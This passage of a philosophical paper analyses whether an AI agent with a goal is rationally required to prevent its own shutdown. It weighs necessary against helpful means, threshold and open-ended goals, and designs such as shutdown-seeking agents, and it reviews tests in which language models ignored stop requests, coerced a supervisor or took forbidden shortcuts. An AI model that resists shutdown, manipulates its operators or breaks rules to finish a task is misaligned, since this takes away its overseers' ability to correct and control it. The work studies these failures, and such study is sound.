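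The objection is right that the necessary-means requirement gives the agent no reason to drop its end, but the requirement gives it no reason to keep the end either. Treating the intention alone as a reason would be the bootstrapping that Broome rejects. If the report is worth delivering, that is a reason to keep the intention, and the agent has to weigh that reason against any reasons for letting the operator switch it off.

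*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues against tracing every reason for a means to the reasons for the end, because this goes wrong when an agent has several permissible options. It proposes that instrumental reasons are reasons to do the necessary act *for the sake of the end*. On this proposal, our agent could have a reason to prevent the shutdown for the sake of the report, but that wouldn't be a reason to stay on for any other purpose. The agent would no longer have that reason once it had sent the report or given it up.

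The agent will also usually have learned something relevant since it adopted its end. It presumably expected then to deliver the report without interfering with anyone, and it now believes that it can't. It can therefore sensibly reconsider that end, like the traveller who learns the price of the ticket.

The operator's decision may also be evidence about the report. Thorstad argues that when people ask an agent to shut down, this is a credible sign that something bad may happen if it carries on. He has catastrophes in mind, but the point also applies on a small scale. The operator may have discovered that nobody needs the report or that its data are wrong. An agent that takes this seriously has a reason to give up its end that it didn't have at nine.

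None of this helps with an agent that cares only about delivering the report and is sure that the operator has no good reason for stopping it. Such an agent could coherently give up that goal, but none of its other attitudes would give it a motive to. The objection is correct about this agent, but it describes the agent's single-mindedness. A less single-minded agent with the same intention and the same beliefs about the switch could rationally let the operator switch it off.

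### The timing problem

Another argument for keeping an end appeals to instrumental rationality. Bostrom says that preserving its goals would help an agent achieve almost any goal. An agent that abandons a goal is much less likely to achieve it, so abandoning it might look like the worst possible failure to take the means.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent isn't instrumentally irrational for failing to keep a goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which concerns adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which concerns choosing ends on the basis of reasons. An agent that abandons a goal, they argue, doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to a goal that it *has*. In a simplified version of one of their cases, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal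 overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal of painting the wall, so she isn't neglecting the means to anything she is aiming at. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it.

The most direct reply is that Marian's mistake comes on the first day, when she decides not to press the button even though she still has her goal and knows that the wall won't be blue unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues consider this reply and accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's end, but they make an exception if the missing means is the goal itself. While an agent still has a goal, it can't fail to achieve it *because it abandoned it*, and once it has abandoned the goal, it no longer has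 that goal to fail at.

The exception is hard to accept. Leaving out a means she believes necessary makes an agent instrumentally irrational, whether or not she ever fails. Suppose that on the first day Marian intends the wall to be blue, believes that it will be blue only if she now intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. Brunero's formula forbids exactly this combination, and she has all three attitudes at the same time.

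But suppose Marian gives up her goal at the moment she decides not to press the button. Then she never has the forbidden combination. One could object that she decides to give up the goal while she still has it, and that this decision stops the wall from being painted. But if that made her irrational, nobody could rationally give up an end because of what the means would involve, and the traveller who cancels a trip because of the ticket price would be irrational too. So the timing argument seems right about an agent that drops its goal, but not about one that keeps its goal while declining to protect it.

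Others will reply that an agent that maximises expected utility would never let its goal change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the usual reasoning. If an agent is wholly fixed on maximising a certain utility function, and can predict that some act would alter that function, it won't choose the act, because it would then no longer maximise what it now values. Suppose an update would leave our agent content with an unfinished report. The agent will refuse the update because it now values that future at 0 and a finished report at 100. Its satisfaction after the update doesn't count in the calculation.

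This is a good reply for maximisers, but it depends on their preferences covering the whole future, including times when they would have different preferences. An intention needn't come with preferences like that. The timing argument is about what instrumental rationality forbids an agent with a goal to do, whereas the maximiser refuses because of what it values.

One can also doubt whether an agent that doesn't mind losing its goal really has it. If a colleague says his goal is to finish a report but is happy to stop wanting to by lunchtime, we might think he was never serious. The doubt has some force, because an intention that disappeared at every pause couldn't guide a plan. But an agent can keep an intention through ordinary distractions and still be willing to give it up for a good reason, so it can be serious about a goal without protecting it from every change.

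The timing argument doesn't apply directly to shutdown because shutdown, unlike goal change, leaves the agent's goal unfinished but unchanged. Suppose that until ten o'clock, when it will be shut down, the agent intends to deliver the report and believes that it will do so only if it intends to prevent the shutdown, but it doesn't intend to prevent it. The agent is then incoherent at half past nine, when it has both the goal and the belief. After ten it isn't running and intends nothing, but that doesn't undo the earlier incoherence. To let the operator switch it off without being incoherent, the agent has to give up its goal before the shutdown, or at least revise its belief that prevention is necessary.

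A shutdown and a change of goal can occur together, as when the operator switches the agent off to give it a new goal. The agent wouldn't then have abandoned its old goal, because somebody else would have replaced the goal while the agent was off. If the agent foresees this and still intends to deliver the report, what its intention requires still depends on whether it believes it must prevent the shutdown to deliver the report.

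### Aristotle's bricks and beams

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) gives a reason to think that self-preservation is more deeply connected with having an end than these arguments allow. Aristotle distinguished what is necessary absolutely from what is necessary *given an end*, which philosophers call hypothetical necessity. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Wood has no tendency of its own to become something to sleep on, but once a carpenter sets out to make a bed, the bed must be stable, roughly horizontal and of a suitable height.

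Fourie treats advanced AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through their design, training and deployment. Given such an end, a period in which to pursue it and a particular environment, certain enabling conditions become necessary even if nobody listed them as goals. Fourie thinks this explains why these systems may have robust tendencies, such as self-preservation, that people will have to manage and can't simply remove like bugs. An opponent could add that an agent whose end comes from outside isn't free to drop it, so it can't really comply with the wide-scope requirement that way.

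Hypothetical necessity supports (2), the premise that the agent must run for long enough to finish, but it doesn't establish what the agent must intend. Fourie describes it as an explanatory relation between an end and its conditions, "not (yet) a claim about deliberation or practical reason". A bed must be stable, but the carpenter sees to that. In the same way, the operator and the electricity company may see to it that the agent keeps running.

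What is necessary also depends on the environment and the time available, as Fourie emphasises. If no shutdown is coming, the agent doesn't have to prevent one in order to deliver its report. If a shutdown is certain and the agent has no other way to deliver the report, preventing the shutdown is necessary for that end. Fourie suggests that shortening the period over which a system plans may make self-preservation less necessary. For example, the agent that can finish by half past ten doesn't need to be running at noon.

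An end that comes from outside can also be temporary. On Fourie's account, makers impose an artefact's end and users sustain it. If the operator switches the agent off because nobody wants the report any more, the people who gave it that end have withdrawn it, and the conditions for achieving it are no longer necessary. The operator could also have imposed a different end from the start, such as finishing the report *unless told to stop*. That end requires the agent to be able to receive an order to stop and act on it, so a working line to the operator is necessary.

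## When the weaker requirement does and does not restrain an agent

An agent that simply intends to deliver its report by noon has no such condition as part of its end. As long as a shutdown is merely possible, its intention doesn't require it either to do anything about the switch or to leave it alone.

### Not required, but not ruled out

Suppose the agent has a complete plan and decides to prevent a shutdown even though it thinks the chance of one is only 0.05. It intends every means it believes necessary, has settled on a sufficient set of means, and has added preventing a shutdown as a helpful extra. This addition violates neither the necessary-means requirement nor the sufficient-means requirement. A patient who takes a second drug to be safe is likewise not incoherent.

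An agent can violate either requirement only by leaving something out. If we fault it for adding a step, we must do so on other grounds, such as a conflict with another of its intentions, an instruction it has disobeyed, or the interests of the operator. So the distinction between necessary and helpful means rebuts the claim that the agent *must* protect itself to finish its task, but it doesn't assure the operator that the agent won't, because the agent's intention doesn't restrain it if its preferences favour prevention.

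Whether prevention is even optional depends on what exactly the agent intends. Some ends turn a helpful step into a necessary one.

### Ends with a threshold

Suppose the operator wants the report by noon "with 99 per cent reliability", and the agent adopts the end of making the chance of delivery at least 0.99. With a 0.05 risk of shutdown, the chance is only 0.95. The agent will probably deliver the report, but it isn't yet achieving its end. If it believes that it can reduce the risk to 0.01 only by intending to prevent a shutdown, the necessary-means requirement applies, and the agent must intend to prevent a shutdown, give up the end, or give up the belief. The preventive act helps exactly as much as it did before, but it is now necessary because the end includes a high chance of success.

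The agent can often reach the threshold in some other way. If the 0.05 risk is spread evenly over five hours and the agent can finish in half an hour, it faces a risk of only 0.005. If the threshold concerns the agent's own confidence, the agent could also ask the operator about any plans to switch it off. Nineteen times out of twenty, an honest answer will raise its confidence above 0.99, and the other time it will learn that a shutdown is coming.

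A threshold can also make an agent remove risks it could otherwise have left in place. The agent facing thirty independent risks of 0.02 each had a 0.98 chance of success after removing all of them except the switch. A threshold of 0.95 would let it leave any two risks in place, since 0.98² ≈ 0.96. A threshold of 0.99 would require it to remove all thirty.

If the threshold is certainty, the agent may never be able to stop. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson 2024) describes a related problem called entrenchment. It arises for an agent that maximises expected utility, gives some probability to every possibility, and values only having *at least* reached its goal. If the goal is a thousand paperclips, the agent makes them, then considers that it may have failed and makes more. After a million, it may be 99.999 per cent confident of having made a thousand, but it can still find ways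 to raise that figure. If the goal is *exactly* a thousand, extra paperclips no longer help, though the agent may keep recounting the ones it has. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a date may be less prone to entrenchment, unless the agent is unsure what time it is.

An agent that merely intends to make a thousand paperclips isn't under this pressure from its intention. Once it believes it has made them, and doesn't question its count, it has no further problem to solve.

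### Ends that go on and on

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone will switch the agent off, independently of other days. The chance of at least one shutdown in n days is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with the chance when the daily risk is 0.1 per cent.

| Length of the task | Chance of a shutdown at 1 per cent a day | Chance of a shutdown at 0.1 per cent a day |
|---|---|---|
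| 1 day | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 26% | 3% |
| 100 days | 63% | 10% |
| 1 year | 97% | 31% |
| 10 years | over 99.9% | 97% |

Now suppose the agent intends to keep a service running continuously for a year. If it does nothing about shutdowns, its chance of success is about 0.026, so it can reasonably believe that it won't succeed unless it now intends to do something about them. If it relies on that belief, the necessary-means requirement applies, even though a shutdown is very unlikely on any given day.

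The requirement is weak here, as it was for the concert organiser who faced two hundred risks. Cutting the daily risk to 0.6 per cent would raise the agent's chance of success to 0.11, and the agent would then no longer need to believe that it had to do more. The requirement also applies only if a shutdown would prevent the agent's end from being achieved. An agent that intends to keep the accounts up to date can catch up after being shut down for a day, and a replacement might keep them just as well.

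Cutting the daily risk by a factor of ten gives the agent about ten times as long before a shutdown becomes almost certain. But if the end has no final date, any fixed daily risk makes a shutdown almost certain eventually. An agent that understands this can't coherently intend to run forever while accepting a fixed risk. It has to keep reducing the risk or give up the end.

Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This is true, but fetching a coffee might take ten minutes, and a risk of 1 per cent a day amounts to about 7 in 100,000 over that time. The remark has more force for a robot whose end is to fetch the coffee every morning for years.

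So someone who doesn't want an agent's task to require self-protection should give the task an end date and avoid phrases such as "make sure" and "whatever happens", which can lead the agent to adopt a very high threshold. It also helps to add that another agent may take over and that an order to stop ends the task. "Keep the accounts for as long as I want you to" is open-ended, but the agent doesn't fail at it if the operator switches it off because the accounts no longer matter.

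Careful wording has limits because an agent may follow the words but miss their point. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, an assistant goes to the corner store for milk and finds none left, so it buys milk from another grocer, sells it to the store and buys it back. Training can also give an agent a different goal from the intended one, such as making as many paperclips as possible instead of a thousand. Even if the agent adopts the right end, preventing a shutdown is usually still permissible.

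### Planning to accept stop orders

An agent's other plans can rule out prevention. Suppose the agent intends to stop when the operator tells it to, and to make sure the operator can always reach it. It believes it can't do this and also disable the switch. If it also intended to disable the switch, it would have intentions that it believed it couldn't carry out together. An agent built to Bratman's design would normally filter out that option before weighing it.

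This differs from giving the agent an aversion to prevention, which a valuable enough report can outweigh. The conflict between the two intentions is the same however valuable the report is. But the demand for consistency is wide-scope too, so the agent could also resolve the conflict by giving up its intention to accept stop orders. That intention restrains the agent only while the agent keeps it, so it is important that high stakes don't easily lead the agent to reconsider it.

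One objection is that anyone who can imitate a stop order could then stop the agent. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that this happens. They planted 32 false shutdown requests in material that each language model read while working, and the models had no way to check where the requests came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 and Grok 4.6 for 15. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen 3.8 27B for none, but both also often kept working after genuine requests.

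One reply is that the agent should intend to accept orders *from the operator* and have some way of recognising them. When Biyani and colleagues let the models check a request's signature, Fable 5's rate of ignoring genuine requests on a set of command-line tasks fell from 23 per cent to 0, and Qwen's fell from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent. But a signature only establishes who sent the order. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop, so they lacked either the intention to accept such orders or the ability to act on it.

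### Agents that won't pay to run for longer

Designers could change the preferences that make preventing shutdown attractive instead of adding an intention. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent may prefer a good report to a bad one if shutdown comes at noon in both cases, but it has no preference between any run that ends at ten and any run that ends at noon. Since it doesn't prefer either length, it won't give up anything to make one of them more likely. Similarly, someone who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream wheel won't bribe the seller to bias the spin.

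Suppose prevention would cut the chance of a shutdown before noon from 0.05 to 0.001, but would lower the agent's payoff by 2 whether or not the shutdown comes. If the shutdown comes, the agent gets 0 for leaving the switch alone and −2 for prevention. If it doesn't come, the agent gets 100 for leaving the switch alone and 98 for prevention. An expected-utility maximiser weights these payoffs by their probabilities. Leaving the switch alone is worth 95 and prevention is worth 0.999 × 98 − 0.001 × 2 ≈ 97.9, so the maximiser chooses prevention. The agent Thornley has in mind ignores the effect on the probabilities and compares the two acts separately for each length of run. Leaving the switch alone is better by 2 in both comparisons, so this agent leaves it alone.

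If preventing shutdown used no resources, the two acts would be equally good for each length, and this reasoning wouldn't rule prevention out. The proposal therefore relies on the plausible assumption that resisting a shutdown nearly always takes some time or computing that the agent could have used for its task.

Thorstad objects that such agents perform worse, because a longer run is often worth having. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button extended the game. The training rewarded agents for varying the length of their games and for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they had. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game a hundred. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects a hundred. An agent that is equally likely to play either game collects 50.5 on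 average, yet it gets a perfect score when each game is compared only with the best possible play for that length. Thorstad likens its reasoning to that of a tax-dodger who notes that he will be richer for not paying whether or not he goes to jail, and so ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

A defender can reply that an agent loses only the gains that come from changing *when it shuts down*, which are the gains that tempt it to resist. It can still plan ahead. If there is a 0.99 chance that it will keep running whatever it does, it will pass up one dollar for its user today to earn three tomorrow. It can also avoid accidents, because designers can define the length of a run by when a shutdown signal arrives, so a robot that dodges a car isn't extending its run. This seems right, but it doesn't remove the problem in the tax-dodger's case. Because an agent ignores the fact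 that its users will switch it off in response, it may do something they would hate. Its designers can correct it afterwards, since it won't resist, but the harm may already have happened.

### Agents that want to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal. The agent's designers then put obstacles in the way and remove them once the agent has done useful work. For example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it in exchange for a finished report.

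This reverses the roles of end and means. The agent intends to be off. If it believes that it will be off only if it intends to write the report, the necessary-means requirement requires it to intend to write the report or give up its end. It has no motive to prevent a shutdown, because that would defeat its end. If the agent learns to open the safe by itself, it will press the button, and its designers will discover its dangerous skill without being harmed by it.

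The main objection, raised by Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015, is that such an agent will manipulate people into switching it off. An agent meant to draw cute animals might produce disturbing pictures until somebody switches it off. The agent would also fail Thornley's test for a solution to the shutdown problem, because the test rules out causing a shutdown as well as preventing one.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with how the obstacles are designed, and that mistakes will be fairly safe because they end with the agent off. The designers can then change the incentives, for example by responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown. They might cut the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing but isn't quite off, so that doing the work becomes the quicker route to shutdown. This reply is reasonable if the agent can only be annoying, but less reassuring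 if it could do serious harm before anyone changed its incentives.

### What tests of language models have found

Published tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure whether a model stops when someone tells it to, not whether it would act beforehand to prevent the order. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant on their test.

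Researchers inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of software work and recorded what each model did next. They tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten different points, for a total of 63,000 trials. With signature checks available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on one collection, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on sessions from real developers. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on every collection. Without signature checks, most rates rose, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 8.5 to 6.7 per cent on the command-line tasks.

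Some tests do give models a chance to interfere with a shutdown in advance. Thorstad recounts one that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and tried to coerce the supervisor into cancelling. The maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues is another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the same setting in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. They traced its resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they made clear that complying with the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. Thorstad reports that it also vanished in three leading models when the team explained the reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. These results are hard to reconcile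 with a strong general wish to survive.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closest to testing the difference between helpful and necessary means. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts interfered with a shutdown, while others involved things like budgets and accounts. The main results pool all seven tasks. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these. They took it in 4 of 210 trials in the basic version, where the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when that procedure was blocked and only the shortcut would complete the task.

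Instructions mattered here too. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 trials when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a clear statement of the relevant rule. Letting the models count a report of the obstacle as a finished task had the same effect, but it changed the task from "finish" to something like "finish or explain why you can't", so the shortcut was no longer necessary. The samples are small, but the result fits the earlier point about how to word an end.

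### Why behaviour doesn't settle which norm an agent follows

The rise from 4 trials to 37 may look like evidence that the models follow something like the necessary-means requirement. They rarely took the shortcut when it was merely helpful and took it far more often when it was necessary. In the other 173 trials they left the task unfinished or at least avoided the shortcut, which a wide-scope requirement also allows. Telling the models that the task was critical didn't raise the rate, whereas an expected-utility maximiser ought to care about the stakes.

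But expected-utility maximisation could produce the same pattern. When the official procedure was available, the models completed about 99 per cent of their tasks, so the shortcut could add only about 0.01 to the chance of success. Such a small gain might not justify breaking a rule, even for a much more valuable task. When the procedure was blocked, the shortcut could raise the chance of success from almost nothing to nearly 1. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their tests record what models do, not the models' underlying goals. A model might also have picked up the habit of trying a shortcut whenever it gets stuck, without following either norm.

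The reasons models give help only a little. On the command-line tasks, Biyani and colleagues classified 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses as calling the request suspicious, 22 per cent as putting the task first, and 24 per cent as giving no justification. They warn that these labels don't establish a model's motive. A model that carries on without comment may have decided to resist or may have failed to take in the request.

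Researchers can narrow the possibilities by changing one thing at a time. *ShutdownMod* included requests announcing that the team had cancelled the task, and models failed to comply with these least often in all three collections. We would expect this if the models resist mainly for the sake of the task, though the requests also differed in other ways. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a test in which a model compares a system already in use with a possible replacement, judging the same figures as the existing system, as the replacement and as a neutral party. If the model's verdict changes with its role, the change can't be due to the figures.

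An agent that leaves the switch alone is just as hard to interpret. It may have a complete plan and no interest in improving its chances, it may not care how long it runs, or it may not have noticed the switch. Suppose one agent maximises expected utility but is averse to preventing shutdown, while another intends to accept stop orders. Both may leave the switch alone while the report is worth little. If the report becomes valuable enough, the maximiser will prevent the shutdown, but the other agent won't unless the higher stakes lead it to reconsider its intention.
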